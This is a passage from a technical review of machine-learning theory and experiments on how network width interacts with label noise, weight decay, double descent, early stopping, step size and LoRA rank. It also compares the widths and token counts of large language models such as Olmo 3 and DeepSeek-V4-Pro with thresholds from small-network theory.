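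The error also grows with width m in linear networks, where it is about ησ²m/4. These networks compute the same kind of function at any width, so the greater expressive power of wide networks is not the cause. ReLU students showed the same growth in simulations. A smaller step size η reduces the error but requires more examples. Even with η = 1/m, the error of networks with S-shaped activations rose with width before levelling off.

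Training the output weights as well removes the harm. With S-shaped neurons, several student neurons come to match each teacher neuron, and their output weights add up to the teacher's. In one run with two teacher neurons and five student neurons, two student neurons matched one teacher neuron and three matched the other. The student network averages several noisy estimates, much as an average of separately trained networks does. For a one-neuron teacher with output weight v, the error falls with width as ησ²v²/(2√3πm).

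ReLU and linear students gained less, and their error stayed constant as width grew, perhaps because their neurons do not each come to match a single teacher neuron. In linear networks, fixing the output weights at 1/m worked better than training them, because it reduces the effective step size as the network widens. The output scale therefore affects both how much noise surplus neurons add and whether they learn features.

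Goldt and colleagues also trained students on finite training sets, reusing examples, with 784 input coordinates, a four-neuron teacher and fixed output weights. The best nonlinear student had four neurons when trained on 39,200 examples, but more than four when trained on 3,136. A four-neuron student also has 3,136 trainable weights, so with the smaller set it may have been at the peak of double descent, where adding neurons lowers the error. The pattern across widths was the same when training was stopped at the best moment.

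### A small weight penalty and the samples it saves

Noise can be in the inputs instead of the labels. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, study a task with correct labels in which the first two of the d input coordinates determine the class and the rest are random signs. The class is +1 when x₁ is ±1 and x₂ is 0, and −1 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is ±1. Four ReLU neurons can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, whose sign always matches the class.

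They compare two ways of learning this rule from n examples:

- A network with at least four neurons, at the global minimum of the logistic loss plus a very small weight penalty, misclassifies a share of new inputs of at most order √(d/n).
- The kernel method that describes an infinitely wide lazy network keeps a constant error rate until n reaches order d².

With 1,000 coordinates, the regularised network needs about 1,000 examples and the kernel about a million, ignoring constants. The penalty favours the few neurons that depend on the informative coordinates. The kernel's features are random and fixed, so it must fit the data largely with features that mix in the uninformative coordinates. More width does not help, because the kernel already corresponds to infinite width.

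The proof uses the margin, the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) over the training examples after scaling all the weights together to length 1. As the penalty goes to zero, the global minimum has the largest possible margin γ. For two-layer networks, the bound on test error is proportional to 1/(γ√n), apart from smaller terms. Since a wider network can reproduce a narrower one, γ never falls as width grows, so the bound never gets worse. By Neyshabur and colleagues' argument, the bound stops improving at n + 1 neurons or fewer.

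All this assumes that training finds the global minimum, and weight decay can make that harder. Wei and colleagues prove that training can find it for infinitely wide networks, using a form of gradient descent that keeps replacing a tiny fraction of the neurons with random ones. They leave open whether the same is true for networks of finite width.

Their experiments still support the benefit of a penalty. On 200 examples from a ten-neuron teacher, networks with large starting weights fitted the training set within 50 steps. Without a penalty, few neurons changed which examples they were active on, a sign of lazy training. With a penalty, the networks moved further from their starting weights over 20,000 steps and predicted better. Nearly all of this training came after the fit was exact, which gave the penalty time to change the features.

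With weaker penalties, test error fell as width grew from 16 to 1,024 neurons on synthetic data and from 64 to 32,768 on MNIST. The MNIST results come from one run per width. If the training set was the usual 60,000 digits, even the widest MNIST network had fewer neurons than training examples, so probably only the synthetic experiment went beyond m = n.

### Tuned weight decay removes the double-descent peak

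The error peaks near the interpolation threshold because an exact fit divides by small singular values s of the feature matrix. A penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ). In the earlier example with two nearly equal features, the exact fit had weights of −9 and 10 and predicted 0.10 on the new input. With λ = 0.01, the weights become 0.50 and 0.55 and the prediction becomes 1.09, almost the same as the prediction after adding a third feature.

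*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in a linear setting, the expected test error never rises with model size if λ takes its best value for each size. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the labels are noisy, and a model of size m receives only the input's components along m random directions. The result holds for every linear target and every number of training examples. Smaller models need a larger penalty because the part of the target that they cannot represent acts as additional noise.

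Experiments gave a similar picture for less tractable models:

| Model | Data | Little or no penalty | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ReLU features | 500 Fashion-MNIST images | double descent | no double descent |
| Five-layer convolutional networks | CIFAR-100, no added label noise | double descent | error largely falls with width |

No single penalty was best for all the convolutional networks, so an experiment that uses the same weight decay at every width can show a peak that tuning would remove. This may explain some of the harm reported near the threshold, but a tuned penalty does not by itself make the widest network much better than a moderately wide one. Tuning also does not guarantee steady improvement on every kind of data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a two-dimensional problem, with more noise in one coordinate than the other, in which even the best penalty gives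 a higher expected error with two examples than with one.

Weight decay also failed in Goldt and colleagues' experiments on fresh examples with fixed output weights, where increasing it raised the error. The student networks were not magnifying noise to fit a fixed dataset exactly, so the penalty probably had no such problem to correct. Taking smaller steps or training the output weights reduced the error instead.

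### Wide networks that learn first and overfit later

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) finds that the effect of noise depends on when training stops. The network uses the 1/m scaling, so its output weights start at about 1. Each label is a function of a single direction of the input, plus noise. In the main example n/(md) is 0.3, so the network has more than three weights per example. With 200 input coordinates, there are 60 examples per neuron, well within mild over-parameterization.

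When the network is large, training with very small steps goes through three stages:

| Training time | Network | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | inner weights turn towards the informative direction | falls together with training error |
| between 1 and m | output weights grow, training error falls slowly | stays roughly constant |
| m or longer | output weights reach about √m and the network fits the noise | rises to the level of a fixed-kernel method |

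In the last stage, the inner weights turn away from the informative direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". The best time to stop training is at the end of the first stage, long before the training error reaches zero.

The delay occurs because, at a fixed n/(md), a wider network needs larger output weights to fit the noise, and these take longer to grow. A theorem by Peter Bartlett implies that a network can fit noise of standard deviation τ only if its output weights have an average size of at least τ√(n/d)/L, where L depends on the activation function. With n/(md) at 0.3, τ = 0.3 and L = 1, this minimum is 1.6 at width 100 and 16 at width 10,000.

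Wider networks get more data in this comparison, because the number of examples n grows in proportion to the width m. On a fixed dataset, the average output weight required by the same formula is the same at every width. So the finding that larger networks overfit later does not directly show that widening a network delays overfitting when the number of examples stays the same.

Early stopping also cannot fix poor generalisation in a network whose output weights start at about √m. Training is lazy at first, and the test error falls only to about that of the best linear approximation to the target. The inner weights later move a long way, but in directions unrelated to the target, and the network fits the noise without ever having learned the feature.

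Most of this account rests on methods from statistical physics and a Gaussian approximation of the network's errors. Simulations of ordinary two-layer networks match it well. Montanari and Urbani also prove that, early in training, a wide network closely follows the equations that describe the first stage. On the timing of overfitting, they prove only that the generalisation gap stays small until a time of about m^(1/4). At width 10,000 that is a time of about 10, ignoring constants, whereas the full analysis puts the onset of overfitting at about 10,000.

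### Large steps can rule out an exact fit

Gradient descent may also be unable to fit noisy labels, however long it runs. Near a minimum, each step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature c by |1 − ηc|. If c is greater than 2/η, this distance grows with every step. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima whose largest curvature is at most 2/η, which is 5 for a step size of 0.4 and 200 for a step size of 0.01.

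Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, apply this to two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs and squared loss. For an exact fit at which gradient descent can settle, a known result limits how sharply the function f can bend:

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The function g gives more weight to bends in the middle of the data than to bends near the edges. Fitting noisy labels exactly requires many sharp bends. If n examples lie about 1/n apart and their labels vary by about σ, the slope has to change by about σn at each example, which adds up to about σn². An exact fit is therefore possible only if the step size η is at most of order 1/(σn²). Qiao and colleagues prove this for evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise. The condition does not depend on width, so adding neurons does not help the network fit the noise.

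In their experiment, a network of 100 neurons trained on 30 noisy examples of a tent-shaped function. A step size of 0.4 gave a smoother function with fewer bends than a step size of 0.01. Putting the noise level into the formula suggests that a network joining all 30 points with straight lines would be unstable for step sizes above roughly 0.07. Test error was lowest at intermediate step sizes, since very large steps also prevent the network from following the true function. Although the network had more than three times as many neurons as examples, the step size controlled its complexity much as a regularisation penalty would.

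Away from the edges of the data, the mean squared error falls like n^(−4/5), the best possible rate for functions with limited total bending. This result assumes that gradient descent reaches a training loss at least as low as that of the true function, which Qiao and colleagues observed in experiments but did not prove. They also assume full-batch gradient descent with a constant step, and leave error bounds for multidimensional inputs to later work. In one dimension, fitting noisy labels at neighbouring points forces a function to bend sharply. Kornowski and colleagues' results show that in high dimensions a network can fit flipped labels with little effect elsewhere, so the one-dimensional argument may not carry over.

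### The effect of width by noise and training method

The table groups the results by label noise and by how training ended.

| Labels | End of training | Effect of extra width on test error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | near-zero loss, conventional scaling | rises towards m = n, then falls to the random-feature level | Ma and colleagues |
| Clean | stopped early, target suits random features | error bound falls at first, then levels off | E and colleagues |
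| Clean | small weight penalty | falls in experiments | Wei and colleagues |
| Noisy | every example fitted, constant true rule | almost none | Kornowski and colleagues |
| Noisy | one pass, output weights fixed at 1 | rises with each surplus neuron | Goldt and colleagues |
| Noisy | one pass, both layers trained | falls for S-shaped neurons, none for ReLU | Goldt and colleagues |
| Noisy | stopped early, small starting output weights | overfitting starts later if data grow with width | Montanari and Urbani |
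| Noisy | best penalty for each size, linear model | never rises | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| Noisy | large constant steps, one-dimensional inputs | cannot produce an exact fit | Qiao and colleagues |

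## Which regime today's large models are in

Researchers can train a small network at every width from one neuron to many times the sample count. Doing the same with large language models would cost too much, but some developers publish enough figures for researchers to compare their models with the same thresholds.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Each token in the training text is one training example, so n is the number of tokens. Most current models are transformers, whose layers pass along a list of numbers, and the length of this list is called the hidden size. Each layer also contains a block of neurons, much like the two-layer network described at the beginning, that takes the list as input and adds its output to it.

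### Width, weights and tokens in two open models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) gives similar details for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose neurons form groups called experts. Each layer has 385 experts of 3,072 neurons, and only seven experts process any given token.

| | Olmo 3 32B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
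|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.5 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Weights | 32 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Hidden size | 5,120 | 7,168 |
| Tokens per unit of hidden size | 1.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Tokens per weight | 172 | 21 |

Both models' widths are far below the sample count, whether width is measured by hidden size or by number of neurons. A layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1.2 million neurons, and its 61 layers together have 72 million, or one neuron for every 460,000 tokens.

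Both models are also below the parameter threshold, but by much less, because each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's neurons has about 21,500 weights. Other models are further below it. DeepSeek (2026) trained the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on about 82 tokens for each of the 552 billion weights in its main network. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 36 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-weight model Qwen 3, or 4,500 tokens per weight.

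### How reliable the comparison is

Tokens are not independent examples, because neighbouring tokens share most of their preceding text and web pages often repeat each other. Ettinger and colleagues removed about two thirds of their filtered web documents as exact copies, then removed near-copies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be at the parameter threshold if every 21 tokens counted as only one independent example, and Olmo 3 would be there if every 172 tokens did.

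An extreme version of this correction counts each training sequence as a single example. Olmo 3's pre-training sequences have 8,192 tokens, so it was trained on about 670 million of them. The model then has 48 weights per example, well above the parameter threshold, but there are still 131,000 examples per unit of hidden size. The conclusion about width is therefore much more secure than the one about weights.

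Two other features of language models make the parameter threshold harder to apply. The formula n/(d+1) is for two-layer networks, but language models are deep, and their weights interact across layers. They also have one output for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for DeepSeek. In Belkin and colleagues' trained network, test error peaked when the number of parameters equalled the number of training examples times the number of outputs. By that count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need millions of times more weights to reach the peak. This probably overstates the requirement, because the model only has to favour the right token, not match 128,000 exact values.

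The target width of language is unknown, so even "mild over-parameterization" may be the wrong description. The widely used Chinchilla scaling law, as Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, present it, predicts the loss on new text from the number of weights N and the number of tokens U:

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the same text can continue in different ways. The term A/N^α shrinks as the model grows but never reaches zero. With the published exponent of 0.34, doubling the number of weights removes about a fifth of it. If the law held at every size, no finite network could express the target exactly, and every current model would be narrower than the target width. A curve fitted over a limited range of sizes cannot prove this, but it does not suggest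 that today's models have more neurons than the target requires.

### When most tokens appear once

Baron and colleagues note that large language models rarely train for more than one pass over their data, which makes the generalisation gap less important. In a single pass, each batch of text is new to the model, so the loss on it estimates the population loss. Ettinger and colleagues, however, deliberately repeated higher-quality text.

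A model trained on each example only once has little chance to memorise it, so the results on exact fits and the peak at m = n apply only in part. Width helps mainly by improving the fit and speeding up learning, as Vyas and colleagues found in their one-pass experiments. The closest theoretical setting is training on the population loss, where Safran and Shamir counted how many runs got stuck, although their Gaussian inputs and known teacher have little in common with language. Noise can still matter, since Goldt and colleagues found that surplus neurons picked it up even when the network was trained on each example once.

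*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which training for up to four passes over the same text was almost as good as training on new text, but the gains from further passes shrank quickly.

### Training repeatedly on limited text

Pre-training comes closer to interpolation when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. The models had 150 million to 1.4 billion weights, or about 0.75 to 7 weights per token. The loss was the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a reduction of 0.1 means that this probability is typically about 10% higher.

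With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes or too many weights raised the loss on new text. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, the 1.4-billion-weight model did worse than the 600-million-weight model. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay as well.

| Weights | Weights per token | Best weight decay | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 16 |
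| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 8 |

After this tuning, loss fell with every increase in size. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. The optimiser multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, which was lower for the larger models, so the amount the weights shrank per step differed less between model sizes than the weight decay settings did. At the peak learning rate, each step shrank the weights by 0.24% in the smallest model and 0.32% in the largest.

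The steady fall agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem on tuned penalties in linear models. But in those linear models, smaller models need larger penalties, so the theorem doesn't tell us how to set the penalty for a language model.

Extra size brought diminishing returns. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43, and the 1.4-billion-weight model is within about 0.04 of that. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models worked better. Three models of 300 million weights each reached a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size, and the fitted limit as more such models are added was 3.34. Training each model for longer with less weight decay lowered that limit to 3.27. Increasing both the size and the number of models gave an estimated limit of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the standard method.

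These limits are extrapolations from four model sizes and a few models per average. The measured results support the same conclusion. The standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match an average of five 1.4-billion-weight models. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

They also trained a single 300-million-weight model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble that averaged eight models. Its loss was 3.36, whereas the best model of that size trained on the original text alone reached 3.57. A network of this size can therefore express a much better function than the one it learns from ordinary training on the limited text. Here the extra weights in the ensemble helped with learning from scarce data, but the final model did not need them.

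### Later tests with limited text

Two papers from 2026 confirm the need for strong weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights on 100 to 400 million tokens. The extra loss from having less text grew with model size, whereas under the Chinchilla law it is the same at every size. Adding a training task that randomly hides part of the input lowered the loss further, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the two largest. Xu and colleagues estimate that this has about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text.

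Their largest model had 14 weights per token in the smallest dataset, well past the parameter threshold. But its hidden size was only 2,048, or one unit for every 49,000 tokens, so even this experiment remained far below m = n.

Baron and colleagues fitted a rule for the best weight decay, using models with up to 398 million weights:

λ = 108 × N^0.398 × R^0.660 / U^0.870

Doubling the number of weights, N, raises the best value by about a third. Doubling the number of passes, R, raises it by more than half, while doubling the number of unique tokens, U, lowers it by almost half.

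With 100 million tokens, Baron and colleagues' rule improved on fixed settings, but the loss of single models still rose at the largest computing budgets they tested. This seems to conflict with the steady improvement that Kim and colleagues found. The difference may arise because Baron and colleagues extrapolated their settings to larger runs, whereas Kim and colleagues tuned each size directly. Averaging several models removed the rise, but by Baron and colleagues' formula, training two models is a better use of computing power than training one only above about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for this amount of text.

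### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a new task, often uses very few examples. If there are 32 labelled examples and the hidden size is in the thousands, the network's width exceeds the number of examples, so the over-parameterization is interpolating.

Lazy training may do less harm in fine-tuning than in training from random weights, because fine-tuning starts with features already learned from a large body of text. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning stayed close to lazy training on many, but not all, language tasks.

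A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, reduces the number of weights to train by keeping a weight matrix W fixed and adding a trainable product BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 164,000 trainable weights instead of 26 million. The adapter is a two-layer network with r hidden neurons and no activation function, so its rank is its width.

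Jang and colleagues prove that, if fine-tuning is lazy, an adapter has no bad local minima when

r(r+1)/2 > Kn

where K is the number of outputs and n the number of examples. The result requires a tiny random change to the loss, which can be as small as desired.

The proof relies on a known result that a local minimum is global if the adapter does not use its full rank. It then rules out local minima where the adapter does use its full rank. At such a minimum, a certain symmetric matrix must send r independent directions to zero, which imposes r(r+1)/2 conditions. The model's errors on the examples supply only Kn adjustable numbers to meet them. If r(r+1)/2 is larger than Kn, the random change to the loss makes it almost impossible to meet all the conditions.

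| Outputs K | Examples n | Smallest rank with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | about 50,600 |

The last row treats every token in a large vocabulary as an output, which makes the required rank far larger than the hidden size of either model above. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for training on ordinary text and is most useful for small classification tasks.

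Jang and colleagues tested linearised versions of pre-trained models on six language tasks with 32 examples each, and on small image and speech tasks. Adapters of different ranks all reached the same training loss, but those with lower rank took longer. Their bound on the error for new data falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and depends on how large a change the task requires, not on the adapter's rank. The bound assumes a particular amount of weight decay.

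Outside lazy training, the guarantees depend on other conditions. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) shows that, under certain curvature conditions, LoRA training ends either at a low-rank global minimum with small weights or at a bad solution with high rank and large weights. Starting the adapter at zero and using weight decay make the bad solution unlikely.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, compare the rank with that of the best solution, r*, instead of with the number of examples. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss over the relevant low-rank directions. Their condition for having no bad minima is then equivalent to

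r/r* > (κ − 1)²

If κ is 3, the adapter's rank must be more than four times the target rank, and if κ is 9, more than 64 times. This resembles mild over-parameterization, since the required rank depends on the target. But the theorem requires the smallest curvature to be positive, so it does not apply if a small dataset leaves some low-rank change with no effect on the loss. The result of Jang and colleagues does not require this, but its threshold grows with the number of examples.

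Zhang and colleagues adapted one matrix in each of two pre-trained models. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, raising the adapter's rank from 4 to 256 increased test accuracy from 61.7% to 66.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 73.2%. A higher rank also lets the adapter express more functions, so these gains do not show that the higher rank removed bad minima. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment with 15,000 examples in which doubling the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to 80.3%.

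### Which small-network results researchers have tested at scale

Experiments on language models support three of the claims about small networks. *Tensor Programs V* found that greater width lowers the loss in one-pass training when the learning rate is scaled suitably. Tuned weight decay prevents or delays the harm from extra weights when text is limited, and averaging several models can work better than enlarging one. The evidence for the last two claims comes from models far smaller than current commercial ones, with at most 1.4 billion weights and 1.6 billion training tokens.

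Nobody has repeated the counts of stuck runs for language models, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. Kim and colleagues' estimated limits varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds, which suggests that the seed makes little difference to how well a run does. But all the runs could still have stopped at similarly bad minima.

The peak in test error at m = n is also untested in language pre-training. Reaching m = n with only 100 million tokens would require a layer of 100 million neurons, about 85 times as many as in a layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The experiments with limited text also used the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on new text, so they were not designed to reach an exact fit. Fine-tuning on a few dozen labelled examples is a more practical way to study width beyond the sample count, but it starts from learned features, so it cannot show whether such a wide network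 would learn them from random weights.
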